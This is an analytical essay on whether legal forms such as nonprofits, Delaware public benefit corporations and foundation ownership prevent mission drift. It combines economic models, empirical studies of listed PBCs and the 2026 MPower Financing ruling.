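# Do legal forms keep organizations to their missions under commercial pressure? The evidence on mission drift

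## What is mission drift, and why might a legal form prevent it?

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's actual conduct away from its stated purpose, usually towards revenue or profit. People mostly use the term for hybrid organizations, which pursue a social purpose and earn their money commercially, such as a bank that lends to poor households or a hospital that was founded by a religious order and now bills insurers. The founders of such organizations worry that a later board or a new owner may keep the name and the slogan but abandon the purpose because it costs money. Some founders therefore adopt a mission lock, a legal device that makes the purpose hard to change. Mission locks range from a clause in the company's charter to giving the whole company to a charity.

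Charities and trusts are centuries old, but organizations now have more legal forms to choose from. Since 2010, most US states have introduced the benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both use Delaware's version. Testing whether any of these forms prevents mission drift is harder than it looks, partly because "drift" is a vague term and partly because organizations choose their own legal forms.

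### Drift, adaptation and failure

Hybrids are prone to drift because of how they are built. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) points out that a hybrid has to account for both social and financial performance, and to several groups with a claim on it. The paper gives the job of avoiding drift mainly to the board, which has to rank and reconcile aims that may conflict. It also distinguishes two ideal types. In an integrated hybrid, the activity that earns the money also serves the mission, as when a lender's customers are the poor people it exists to help. A differentiated hybrid keeps the two activities separate, like the company described in *Mission alignment in the hybrid organization* (Kurland, 2022), which sells training to corporations to pay for bringing educational materials to students in mobile schools.

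Drift would look different in each. If the training business starts to displace the mobile schools, the change shows up in the budget. An integrated lender has no such budget line, so an outsider would have to look at who gets the loans and on what terms. Many companies fall between these two. Gamble, Parker and Moroz (2020), in *Measuring the Integration of Social and Environmental Missions in Hybrid Organizations*, describe a maker of rain barrels that also talks to its customers about water conservation. The message fits the product, but the company could drop it and still sell barrels.

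Scholars do not agree on what counts as drift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines it as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. The paper argues that such a gap can be beneficial, because an organization that never departs from its past may not survive changing circumstances. Under this definition, however, a company could reduce drift through advertising without changing its conduct. The paper's own example is Facebook, which had long described its mission as making the world more open and connected. When criticized over privacy and elections, the company adopted a new statement about building community and bringing people closer together, then ran an advertising campaign. Changing the statement did not in itself protect users' data. Conduct is therefore a better measure for testing a mission lock, and a change of wording is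 at most a reason to examine conduct.

Legitimate adaptation is harder to tell from drift. A rough test is whether someone who cared only about the stated purpose could have wanted the change. A lender to the poor that closes branches and moves to mobile phones passes easily. One that moves to richer customers because large loans cost less to administer seems to fail, unless the profit on those loans pays for more small ones, which outsiders may not have the figures to check. *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a reply to Grimes and colleagues, argues that observers have no fixed point from which to measure drift when an organization has several interwoven purposes. A nanotechnology startup that spends more on basic research might be neglecting its products or preparing better ones. The paper also recalls that the Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus accused microfinance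 lenders of drift when many of them took for-profit form. The criticism faded as defenders replied that only public capital could bring loans to enough poor people. Their argument was respectable, but only evidence about borrowers could show whether they were right.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also object to grouping drift with deliberate strategy. They note that earlier writers saw drift as slow and unintended, something people recognize only in retrospect. The distinction matters for explaining why organizations change, but it matters less for judging a mission lock, since a founder who ties a company to a purpose wants protection from both unintended drift and a sale approved by the board. Drift does need to be distinguished from conversion, which is a change from nonprofit to for-profit form or control (microfinance writers call it transformation). A conversion happens on a specific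 date and is recorded in documents, and drift may or may not follow it.

Failing at a mission is also different from drifting from it. The airline JetBlue once said its mission was to bring humanity back to air travel. Grimes and colleagues write that passengers saw it as mistreating them, at an estimated cost to the company of nearly $30 million. An airline that strands passengers through bad planning has failed at its mission without abandoning it, but it would be drifting if it kept stranding them because spare crews were expensive.

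### The legal forms

The commitments in a legal form matter less than who has the power under it to change the organization's purpose, to act when managers ignore that purpose, and to choose the managers.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus, and some hospitals and universities earn large ones, but a rule called the non-distribution constraint bars it from paying that surplus to the people who control it. In the United States the board can usually amend the purpose, although a charity's existing assets stay tied to charitable use and a major change or sale may need approval from a court or the state attorney general. The attorney general is also the main enforcer, since donors and beneficiaries can seldom sue. The board hires the managers and often picks its own successors. *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser 2002) stresses that such boards are under little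 pressure, because they face no powerful shareholders or takeover threats and rarely answer to anyone outside. Many nonprofits also have an asset lock, which keeps the organization's property from passing into private hands. *The Asset Lock*, an article in the *European Business Law Review*, notes that such rules do not directly apply to ordinary companies that intend to distribute profits.

**Benefit corporation.** B Lab, a US nonprofit, wrote the model statute. Maryland passed the first version in 2010, and by December 2021 Kurland counted 37 states with such a law, plus Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, calls its version the public benefit corporation (PBC) and requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the stated benefit, and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders vote on changes to the purpose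 and elect the directors, who hire the managers. Shareholders also hold the main right to sue, while the customers or neighbors named in the purpose generally cannot. These powers therefore belong to people whose returns the purpose may reduce. However, the statute helps directors who want to keep the mission because, as Kurland explains, it protects them against shareholders who sue them for failing to put shareholders first.

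A **Certified B Corp** has a label from B Lab, not a distinct legal form, though it is often confused with a benefit corporation. When Gamble and colleagues conducted their study in 2014 and 2015, a company had to score at least 80 out of 200 on an assessment of its governance and its treatment of workers, community and environment. The owners can still change the company's purpose and its managers, and B Lab can enforce its standards only by refusing or withdrawing the label.

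**Foundation or trust ownership.** A foundation or charitable trust holds the controlling stake in a business. Eldar and Orberg (2026) define control as a majority of votes, the power to appoint the company's board, or a comparable right. Thomsen (2026) lists Hershey, Patagonia, Rolex, Bosch and the publisher of *The Guardian* among the companies owned this way, and describes the foundations as legally accountable to the purpose in their charters. The foundation's or trust's board often appoints its own members. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found it striking that so many successful companies have lasted so long under such boards. The board votes the controlling shares, so it decides, directly or indirectly, who runs the business. Changing the purpose is usually difficult. Under the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model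 Law*, a proposed template for national legislation, a charter amendment requires significantly changed circumstances and the consent of a public authority, according to Philea (2026), an association of European foundations. These requirements provide a legal test for telling adaptation from drift. The authority also enforces the charter, though how actively it does so varies by country.

**Special shares and independent boards.** An ordinary company can issue one share that carries a veto over changes to its purpose or over its sale, and give that share to a charity or a trustee. The holder then enforces the mission, but ordinary shareholders still choose the managers unless the share also carries a right to elect directors. Alternatively, the parent company can stay commercial and put a subsidiary, or one set of decisions, under a board that must serve the mission. Such a board may have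 real power or none, depending on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, whether it can hire and fire the chief executive, and who can amend the document that created it.

### Why the form might change behavior

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, gave the standard economic answer in 1980. Some buyers cannot judge or control what they pay for. A donor who sends money for famine relief does not see the food arrive, and a family that pays a nursing home does not see the care given at night. Hansmann called this contract failure. He argued that people are more likely to trust a seller who is not allowed to pocket the savings from cheating them, and that the non-distribution constraint creates such sellers.

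Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the argument into a short model. The entrepreneur may be entirely selfish and the buyer may be well informed, but no court can verify quality, so a buyer who gets shoddy work has no remedy. Their examples are a school that replaces its teachers with cheaper, less competent ones, and a nursing home that sedates its patients because sedatives cost less than attention.

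The entrepreneur first chooses for-profit or nonprofit status, then sells one unit and collects the price *P*, and only afterwards chooses the quality *q* and delivers. Producing quality *q* costs *c*(*q*), and each further increase in quality costs more than the last. The entrepreneur also suffers a non-cash loss of *b* for each unit by which quality falls short of a benchmark *q*\*. This loss can represent a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

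A for-profit owner keeps whatever cash is left, and so chooses *q* to maximize

*P* − *c*(*q*) − *b*(*q*\* − *q*).

The price is already in the bank and drops out of the choice. The owner cuts quality as long as the cash saved exceeds the non-cash cost, and stops where

*c*′(*q*) = *b*,

with *c*′(*q*) standing for the cost of the last unit of quality.

A nonprofit entrepreneur cannot take the surplus home. It has to go on perquisites, such as better offices, longer holidays or a lighter workload, and a dollar spent that way is worth only *d* to the entrepreneur, where *d* is less than 1. The aim becomes to maximize *d*[*P* − *c*(*q*)] − *b*(*q*\* − *q*), and the stopping point is

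*d* · *c*′(*q*) = *b*, or equally *c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*.

Since *b*/*d* is larger than *b*, and since the cost of another unit rises with quality, the nonprofit stops cutting sooner and delivers the better product. (The body of the article calls the cost function concave at this point. That is a slip; the proof in the appendix uses a convex one, and the result depends on it.)

As an example with invented numbers, let *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2, so that the last unit of quality costs *q*, and let *b* = 4, *d* = 0.8 and *q*\* = 10. Buyers foresee the quality they will get and pay 100 for the benchmark and 10 less for each unit below it.

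| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 4 | 5 |
| Price | 40 | 50 |
| Production cost | 8 | 12.5 |
| Surplus | 32 | 37.5 |
| Worth of the surplus to the entrepreneur | 32 | 30 |
| Non-cash cost of the shortfall | 24 | 20 |
| Net gain to the entrepreneur | 8 | 10 |

At quality 5, a small further cut in quality saves cash at a rate of 5 per unit and damages reputation at a rate of 4, so an owner who keeps the cash makes the cut. The nonprofit entrepreneur values the same saving at only 0.8 × 5 = 4, which equals the loss in reputation, and so has no reason to cut further. Here even the selfish entrepreneur prefers nonprofit status, which yields 10 rather than 8, because buyers pay more for a promise they can believe.

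With these numbers, the entrepreneur prefers nonprofit status only if buyers value a unit of quality at more than 9. (The article's formal proposition prints this threshold the wrong way round, but its proof and the accompanying discussion have it right.) The preference also depends on how much money there is to be made. Suppose buyers will pay 20 more at every level of quality. The for-profit entrepreneur's gain rises to 28 but the nonprofit's only to 26, because the nonprofit entrepreneur takes the extra money as perquisites, which are worth a fifth less than cash. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This is a problem for anyone relying on the form to lock in a mission, because an organization that chose it when poor has the most reason to regret it once it is rich.

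The commitment therefore depends on limits to conversion. Suppose the entrepreneur in the table could collect 50 as a nonprofit and then convert to a for-profit. The best course would be to deliver quality 4, keep 42 in cash and bear a non-cash cost of 24, for a gain of 18, compared with 10 from honoring the nonprofit form. Buyers who expected this would pay only 40, and the commitment would be worthless. Glaeser and Shleifer recognize the problem but judge nonprofit status "pretty credible" because US law restricts what a converted firm may do with the profits, though they concede that some abuses occur.

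If *b* is zero, the conditions for the two forms become identical and both entrepreneurs cut quality to the minimum. The constraint strengthens an existing reason to behave well, whether reputation or conscience, but cannot create one. The nonprofit's quality advantage also depends on *d*. A nonprofit that pays its executives bonuses out of the surplus moves *d* towards 1, and at *d* = 0.95 the quality in the example falls to about 4.2, hardly above the for-profit's.

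The same reasoning applies to forms that Glaeser and Shleifer did not discuss. A benefit corporation's owners still receive their profits in cash, so *d* stays at 1, and the statute can improve conduct only by raising *b*, through embarrassment or the fear of a lawsuit. Foundation ownership lowers *d* for the board in control, though perhaps not for managers who hold stock or for outside investors with a minority stake. If the theory is right, the benefit corporation should improve conduct only slightly, and foundation ownership should improve it more.

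Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund still rank Hansmann's theory as the leading economic explanation in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, but in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) they argue that it no longer fits the facts. Universities remain nonprofit even though rankings now tell students a good deal about them, and most dental practices are for-profit even though patients know little about dentistry. Their alternative emphasizes purpose itself, drawing on management research and behavioral economics. The rankings example weakens Glaeser and Shleifer's version less than Hansmann's, because theirs never required the buyer to be ignorant. Dentists are hard for both versions to explain, though Glaeser and Shleifer can partly answer that patients can easily change dentists or get a second opinion. They also allow that reputation, competition or certification may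 substitute for the nonprofit form. Diamond sellers, for example, are for-profit, and buyers rely on grades from the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit.

### How drift can happen anyway

Funding is the most obvious cause of mission drift, and it can operate without anyone being greedy. An organization that depends on one funder tends to do what that funder will pay for. Glaeser and Shleifer cite figures from the economist Burton Weisbrod showing that private contributions covered 53.5% of American nonprofits' operating expenditure in 1964 and 23.6% in 1993. Their model offers a reason for such a decline. Donations improve quality by making additional perquisites less tempting, but this effect is weaker when the organization already has plenty of income, so donors who understand this give less as sales grow. The budget then depends less on people who gave because they cared about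 the purpose and more on paying customers.

A new owner can pull an organization away from its mission faster than a funder can. Anyone who buys enough votes in a benefit corporation can replace its directors and drop its purpose. Nobody can buy a nonprofit this way, but its board can sell the hospital or insurance business it runs. A foundation can also sell the shares it owns, unless the charter or the law forbids it. The European model law sets stricter conditions for such a sale if the foundation's core purpose is to own a particular business.

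An organization can drift from its mission when its staff changes, even if its owners stay the same. Grimes and colleagues cite research by Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado on microfinance institutions, whose staff could shift their priorities towards banking or social development relatively easily. A lender that hires bankers for their financial skills may find some years later that none of its staff puts reducing poverty first. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that internal disagreement can protect an organization with several purposes, because groups that care about different things keep one another from taking over. A new chief executive who ends the disagreement may also remove that protection.

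Targets do similar damage. A lending board can see repayment rates every month, while a loan's effect on a family takes years to appear and is hard to measure even then. Strong rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the rest, as economists who study jobs with several tasks, notably Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, have shown, so a lender can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it.

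All these routes are easier to take when enforcers are inactive, and most enforcers have reasons to be. An attorney general oversees thousands of charities with a small staff. A benefit corporation's shareholders may sue if it neglects its purpose, but they would be spending their own money to lower their own returns. The intended beneficiaries have a motive to sue but usually lack the right. Foundation boards answer to supervisors, some of whom watch more closely than others, and IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* adds that, without a share in the profits, a board's commitment to running the company well depends on its individual members.

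Mission drift can also favour staff rather than profit. Glaeser expects nonprofits with weak oversight to evolve into something like workers' cooperatives, run for the comfort of their staff, with competition in outside markets as the main check. This extends his earlier model, in which surplus can only be spent on perquisites, so some of it goes to them. A mission can also be locked in too tightly. Philea warns that a foundation with too rigid a purpose may become economically ineffective as its market changes.

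### How researchers look for drift

Researchers cannot observe a mission directly, so they use proxies. Studies of microfinance use average loan size, on the disputed assumption that smaller loans go to poorer people. Studies of hospitals and insurers usually use prices, staffing, death rates and the amount of care for people who cannot pay. Researchers also use spending data to measure how much of an organization's income goes to its declared purpose. For benefit corporations, they often have little beyond the companies' own reports, which show whether a company reported but provide little evidence of how it behaved.

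Two reasonable measures can disagree about the same company. Gamble and colleagues built an index of how much a firm's revenue depends on its social or environmental mission, applied it to about 250 certified B Corps in North America, and found that its results did not match B Lab's scores. A tile maker that treats its workers well and gives 1% to charity can do well on B Lab's assessment even though selling tiles requires neither.

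Glaeser and Shleifer identify a deeper problem. Their theory concerns quality that no court can verify, and statisticians will often be unable to measure it either. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals might therefore look the same in the data even if they differ in the quality the theory is about. This should make anyone cautious about a finding of "no difference", but the theory becomes hard to refute if every null result can be attributed to unmeasured quality.

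Study designs vary as much as measures do. Kurland's study follows one company, EA Engineering, an environmental consultancy of about 600 people. It had been founder-owned, then listed on the stock market, then private again before it became a wholly employee-owned PBC in 2014. Kurland drew on more than 1,200 emails, 233 documents and dozens of interviews to describe in detail how the company tried to keep its purpose alive, including a proposal for eight hours of paid volunteering a year. But the chief executive chose the interviewees, and the study has no comparable company that kept its old legal form. A study like this can show how a mission survives from day to day, but not whether the legal form was the cause.

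Researchers usually estimate the effect of a change in legal form with a matched comparison, which compares organizations that changed form with similar ones that did not, often before and after the change. If prices rose by 15% over three years at hospitals that converted and by 10% at similar hospitals that stayed nonprofit, the estimated effect of conversion is the 5-point difference. This assumes that prices would have risen equally in both groups without conversion, which is often doubtful because hospitals do not convert at random. Glaeser and Shleifer note that many converted when managed-care insurers reduced their revenue, and a hospital short of money might have raised its prices or cut its staff under any form. Matching hospitals on their earlier finances helps, but only to the extent that the trouble appears in their accounts.

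This is a selection effect, a difference that existed before the legal form and that observers mistake for its result. The model shows how large it could be. In the richer market from the example, where buyers pay 20 more, a founder with *b* = 4 prefers for-profit status and delivers quality 4. A founder who cares more, with *b* = 6, narrowly prefers nonprofit status and delivers 7.5. An observer who simply compared the two would attribute the whole gap of 3.5 to the nonprofit form. But the more caring founder would have delivered 6 even as a for-profit, so 1.5 of the gap is due to the form and the other 2 to the difference between the founders.

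Survivorship bias also affects surveys of certified companies. Gamble and colleagues approached 918 private companies that held B Corp certification at the time. That sample suited their purpose, but it cannot show how often certified companies drift. Suppose 100 companies earn the certification, and over ten years new investors push 30 of them to abandon both their purpose and the certification. A survey of current B Corps would include only the other 70, which would still appear committed to their missions. It would also miss companies that kept to their purpose until it bankrupted them, and this omission creates the opposite bias, making hybrids look more commercial than they were.

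## Do benefit corporation laws bind companies to their stated benefit?

Benefit corporation laws bind companies only loosely, because shareholders can enforce the stated benefit or vote it out of the charter. But the legal form protects a board that wants to spend money on the company's purpose. Whether the board continues to want this depends largely on who owns the company, and a case that a Delaware court decided in July 2026 shows how quickly that can change.

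### The duty and who can enforce it

A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) by declaring in its charter that it is one and naming a specific benefit, such as reducing poverty. Its directors must then balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit. The statute assigns no weights to these three interests, so a board that nearly always favours returns could still argue that it had balanced them.

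Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are usually thought to owe their loyalty to shareholders alone, and may look after workers or neighbours only if doing so serves shareholders. This restricts them less than it seems to, because an ordinary board can generally protect itself by declaring that its generosity serves shareholders in the long run, as Dammann (2024) notes in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need to make that claim, which matters most when the generosity plainly costs money.

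If a company's charter promises to support economic development in a particular city and the company ignores the city, the city cannot sue, but shareholders with enough stock can. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives the threshold as 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An investor with $2 million of stock can therefore sue a listed company valued at $10 billion, but would need $200 million of stock to sue a private company of the same value.

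Shareholders who meet the threshold must still overcome the directors' safe harbour. The statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, if they had no personal interest in it, and if it was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the protection that directors of ordinary companies have under the business judgment rule. Dammann points out that the statute replaces that rule's good-faith requirement with a generously worded test of reasonableness.

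Money damages are unlikely too. Shareholders seldom lose anything when a company neglects its public benefit, and they may well gain. Most charters also waive directors' liability for damages except in cases such as disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance counts as neither unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a legal form that lets owners take their profits in cash can improve conduct only by making bad conduct more embarrassing or more likely to end in court. Delaware has made such lawsuits unlikely, so any improvement has to come mostly from embarrassment, which requires someone outside the company to know what it has been doing.

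Delaware requires little disclosure. A public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement on its benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement or measure itself against an outside standard unless its own governing documents require that. The model statute that B Lab promoted in other states calls for a public annual report that assesses the company against a third-party standard. Early compliance was poor. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he checked had produced the required report.

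That figure comes from the first years of the form, when many of the companies were tiny and some owners may not have known about the duty. But it also reflects a lack of policing. States do not separate benefit corporations from other companies in their published statistics, and the last government count that Dammann could find, from April 2015, found at least 2,144. Officials who don't know which companies owe a report will not notice which reports are missing. In Minnesota, by contrast, benefit corporations file their reports with the secretary of state and lose their status if they fail to file. Such a rule can get reports written, but it cannot make them candid, because companies still describe their own conduct.

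### Leaving the form

When Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, an existing company could adopt the form only if 90% of its shares voted in favour. The legislature lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and then, in 2020, to the simple majority that applies to other charter amendments. The 2020 reform also let a PBC turn back into an ordinary company with a majority of its shares instead of a supermajority, and it removed a special right that had let shareholders of an ordinary company demand a court's valuation of their shares when it became a PBC.

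These changes made the form less daunting to adopt, because a company that regretted it could leave it. They also removed the part of the statute that most resembled a mission lock. The board still has to propose the amendment, but under the default rules shareholders can replace a board that refuses.

Dammann thinks the danger is greatest when control changes hands. Suppose a PBC could earn $100 million a year but spends $20 million of that on its public benefit, and suppose investors value companies at ten times their earnings. The company is worth $800 million as it stands and $1 billion without the benefit. A buyer can offer $900 million, which gives the existing shareholders a handsome premium, then drop the benefit by majority vote and sell the company for $1 billion. The more a PBC sacrifices for its purpose, the more a buyer can make by ending it. (If the benefit pays for itself through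 a better reputation or keener staff, the buyer has no reason to end it, but in that case nobody needed a legal form to protect it.)

### What listed companies put in their charters

The statute only sets defaults, and a company that wants a stronger commitment can write one into its charter. To find out how many had done so, Dammann looked at the 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, all of them incorporated in Delaware. He left out one shell company that existed only to acquire another business. Laureate Education, which runs universities, was the first to list, in 2017. Nine went public through an ordinary share offering, five by merging with a listed shell company, and two by listing their existing shares directly. The other three were already listed when they became PBCs.

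He matched each PBC with 20 ordinary Delaware companies that had been listed for the same number of years and had similar total assets. Two of the PBCs had no usable financial data, so the comparisons cover 17 PBCs and 340 ordinary companies. He then coded the charters by hand, using the version in force in the year the PBC first traded with that status.

The obvious protection is a clause requiring a supermajority of shareholders to end PBC status or change the benefit. Only four of the 19 charters had one. Most of the drafters of the other 15 knew about supermajority clauses, since 13 of those charters used them to protect other provisions. Few can have been relying on the statute instead, because all but one of these companies first traded as a PBC in 2020 or later, and the statutory supermajority requirement was removed in 2020.

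Nine of the 19 had dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually the founders, more votes per share than everyone else. Counting either device, 11 of the 19 charters had some protection against an ordinary majority of investors. But the two devices protect different things. A supermajority clause makes the purpose itself harder to remove. Dual-class shares keep the founder in control, and a founder who loses interest in the purpose, or needs the money, can use those same votes to abandon it. Technology companies with no declared public benefit use dual-class shares all the time. Dammann reports that PBCs used them somewhat more often than the matched companies, though the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. (The percentages printed for this comparison, 94% and 81%, cannot be squared with nine companies out of 19, so the difference deserves little weight.)

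On nearly everything else, PBCs looked like ordinary companies:

| | PBCs | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Charter waives directors' liability | 100% | 100% |
| Charter restricts where shareholders may sue | 82% | 69% |
| Classified board, with only some seats up for election each year | 76% | 77% |
| Supermajority needed to remove a director | 82% | 82% |
| Provisions shielding the board from shareholders (out of 6) | 5.06 | 5.00 |
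| Combined environmental, social and governance score (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.34 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Any of the 19 PBCs could have encouraged enforcement of its purpose by offering to pay the legal costs of shareholders who sued over it, but none did. Their boards are well shielded from impatient investors, which ought to help a mission, but so are the boards of other listed companies of similar age and size. Lawyers seem to have taken the standard charter for a company going public and added a paragraph about the benefit.

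The last row of the table comes closest to measuring conduct, but its evidence is the weakest. The data firm Refinitiv had scores for only nine of the PBCs, compared with 145 of the matched companies. A sample of nine could easily miss a real but modest advantage. The scores also date from each company's first year as a listed PBC, too early to show any later drift, and researchers disagree about whether such ratings measure anything useful. So this comparison gives no sign that PBCs behave better, but it isn't strong evidence that they behave the same.

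PBCs did pay lower dividends than their matches and carried about half as much debt relative to their assets. Dammann suggests that companies with a social purpose might keep more cash free to spend on it. That is possible, but he did not match companies by industry, and young firms in fast-growing industries tend to pay no dividends and borrow little regardless of their charters.

Certification was more popular than legal protection. Of the 17 PBCs still listed at the end of 2023, nine held B Lab's certification and another three operated through certified subsidiaries. Dammann stresses that certification describes a company's past performance and does not guarantee its future performance. The online marketplace Etsy let its certification lapse two years after going public.

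### Tighten the law or wait?

Several scholars had already proposed stricter rules. Ofer Eldar would require certification, Ellen Berrey would make it harder to become a benefit corporation, Murray would tighten reporting, and Joseph Yockey would make companies submit to an independent social audit. Dammann, who lists these proposals, thinks they are all premature, at least for listed companies.

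Dammann's main reason is that listed PBCs are new and their lawyers are still learning. Only two law firms, Latham & Watkins and Cooley, had advised PBCs on going public more than once. He found that companies whose law firms had more experience of such deals were more likely to have a supermajority clause or dual-class shares. Each earlier deal was associated with an increase of roughly nine percentage points in that probability. If inexperience explains the weak charters, they may improve without legislation as lawyers gain experience.

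This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a regression with only 19 observations. Latham worked on seven of the deals, for either the company or its underwriters, and no other firm worked on more than three, so the result may largely reflect one law firm's clients. The founders of those companies might have insisted on dual-class shares even without a mission. Dammann calls the finding consistent with his account, and the data don't support much more than that.

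He also argues that commitment has drawbacks. Customers who care about an endangered species today may care more about carbon emissions in ten years, and a company bound to the first cause could fail. Making lawsuits easier encourages lawyers to file frivolous ones for the fees. Directors who are protected from shareholders may expand the company for their own benefit, and founders with extra votes may enrich themselves. Even a supermajority clause can let a minority of shareholders hold out for a private payoff when the company needs to change. Companies might sensibly differ in how tightly they bind themselves, and one rule for all of them would prevent that. He adds that federal legislation would be worse than a change in Delaware law, because it is harder to undo and would end experiments by the states.

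The third part of his case is that most listed PBCs already accept some commitment beyond what the law demands. He counts 16 of the 19, or 84%, as having a supermajority clause, dual-class shares or B Lab certification. Excluding certification, which a company can simply give up, lowers the count to 11. Also excluding dual-class shares, which protect a founder's control rather than a purpose, leaves only the four companies with a supermajority clause. Four out of 19 is the relevant figure for a customer or employee who wants to know whether the benefit will survive if the company's leaders change their minds.

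The reformers' proposals, which predate Dammann's study, include an independent audit, which is meant to establish what a company actually does. Dammann did not measure this, and a charter shows only how hard it would be to change the company's stated purpose. Even if every listed PBC adopted a supermajority clause, a board could keep the clause and quietly stop spending money on the benefit, and under the present rules few people would find out. Dammann also says little about the risk of waiting. A founder can write a strong charter before selling shares to the public, but afterwards needs the new shareholders' votes to strengthen it, so each company that lists with a weak charter will probably keep it.

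His objection to a single mandatory level of commitment is more persuasive, but it applies only weakly to disclosure, because a company can report what it spends on its benefit and still decide how firmly to bind itself to that benefit. Better reporting would also produce the evidence he wants lawmakers to wait for.

Investors' behaviour gives some idea of how much the form costs them. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), identified 295 Delaware PBCs that had received investment between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds, including leading mainstream funds as well as specialists in social investing, had put more than $2.5 billion into them. Dammann takes this as a sign that more PBCs will eventually go public. The investment would also make sense if professional investors had read the statute and concluded that it would rarely reduce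 their returns, or if they believed that a sincere purpose attracts good staff and loyal customers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and because it included only companies that had raised money, it does not show how many PBCs investors turned away.

### MPower and its lenders

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, has issued more than $600 million in loans to international students who want to study in the United States. The details of its 2025 rescue come from a lawsuit by some of its shareholders, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, which Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed before trial. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so nobody has tested them.

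In late 2024 MPower seemed to be nearing profitability, but its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and an attempt to raise new equity had failed. On January 20 two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million, and together they owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had also already chosen two of its directors. On January 30, a day before the deadline, the firms raised their offer to $20 million but added the condition that they could convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25. Investors in MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had paid $15.50 a share. Full conversion would raise the two firms' stake to about 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

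The board accepted the terms on a non-exclusive basis, with Tilden Park's two directors abstaining, and then appointed a committee of three independent directors to look for a better deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and gave outside bidders until mid-March to make offers. The adviser turned away a group of existing shareholders who proposed to raise $20 million themselves. The company's lawyer and its chief executive had recommended a shareholder vote on the deal, and one of Tilden Park's directors had objected. In March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to oppose the deal and demand a vote. The committee approved the financing on March 28, and the shareholders never got a vote.

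Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for helping. They relied on the 1986 *Revlon* decision, which requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), no Delaware court had decided whether that rule applies to a public benefit corporation.

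Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to maximize the price, because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance. The safe harbour settled the case, so he did not decide whether courts should still examine such deals more closely than ordinary business decisions, perhaps by asking whether the balancing was reasonable. The shareholders conceded that the committee members were independent and had not been grossly negligent. They complained that the adviser had not searched the market thoroughly, but Cook replied that this concerned only the shareholders' financial interests, one of the three the directors had to weigh. MPower had plainly received something of value, so a sensible person could have approved the deal. Because the directors had not breached their duties, the lenders could not have assisted a breach.

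PBC status therefore protected the directors. They could accept a deal that was harsh on shareholders without having to show that it was the best price available. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, stressed in its summary of the ruling that directors both can and must balance the competing interests. A mission-minded board needs that freedom when a high bidder plans to strip the company and a lower one would keep it going. The committee may have used its freedom for this purpose, since a student lender that defaults on its own debts can do little for students.

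But nobody had to show that it did. The shareholders argued in a late brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected the argument because they had left it out of their complaint and had no facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing. The directors won without producing any documents about students. The shareholders' grievance was about dilution, and the students, who had the most direct interest in MPower's purpose, had no right to sue.

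The safe harbour even made an ordinary shareholder complaint harder to bring. In a conventional company, plaintiffs who claim that the directors searched the market badly need only address the shareholders' interest. In a PBC, on Cook's reasoning, they must also allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about the people affected and the public benefit. The MPower shareholders would probably have lost under either form, given what they had conceded and the liability waiver in the company's charter, but the form might change the outcome for other plaintiffs.

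Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling, which concerned a thin complaint and did not address what the two lenders might owe the other shareholders if they counted as controlling owners. A higher court could also disagree. Parties in Delaware generally have 30 days to appeal a final judgment. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026, though one may have been filed.

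For MPower's mission, the governance agreement that accompanied the loan matters more than the ruling. It entitles Tilden Park to appoint four directors and King Street three. MPower also needs both firms' written consent to issue shares, take on debt, merge, amend its corporate documents, or hire and fire managers. The debt was due to convert into shares by the end of 2025, but the court record does not show whether it did. After conversion, the two firms would together hold 85% of the shares, enough to turn MPower into an ordinary company even if a clause required a two-thirds majority, a kind of protection most listed PBCs lack.

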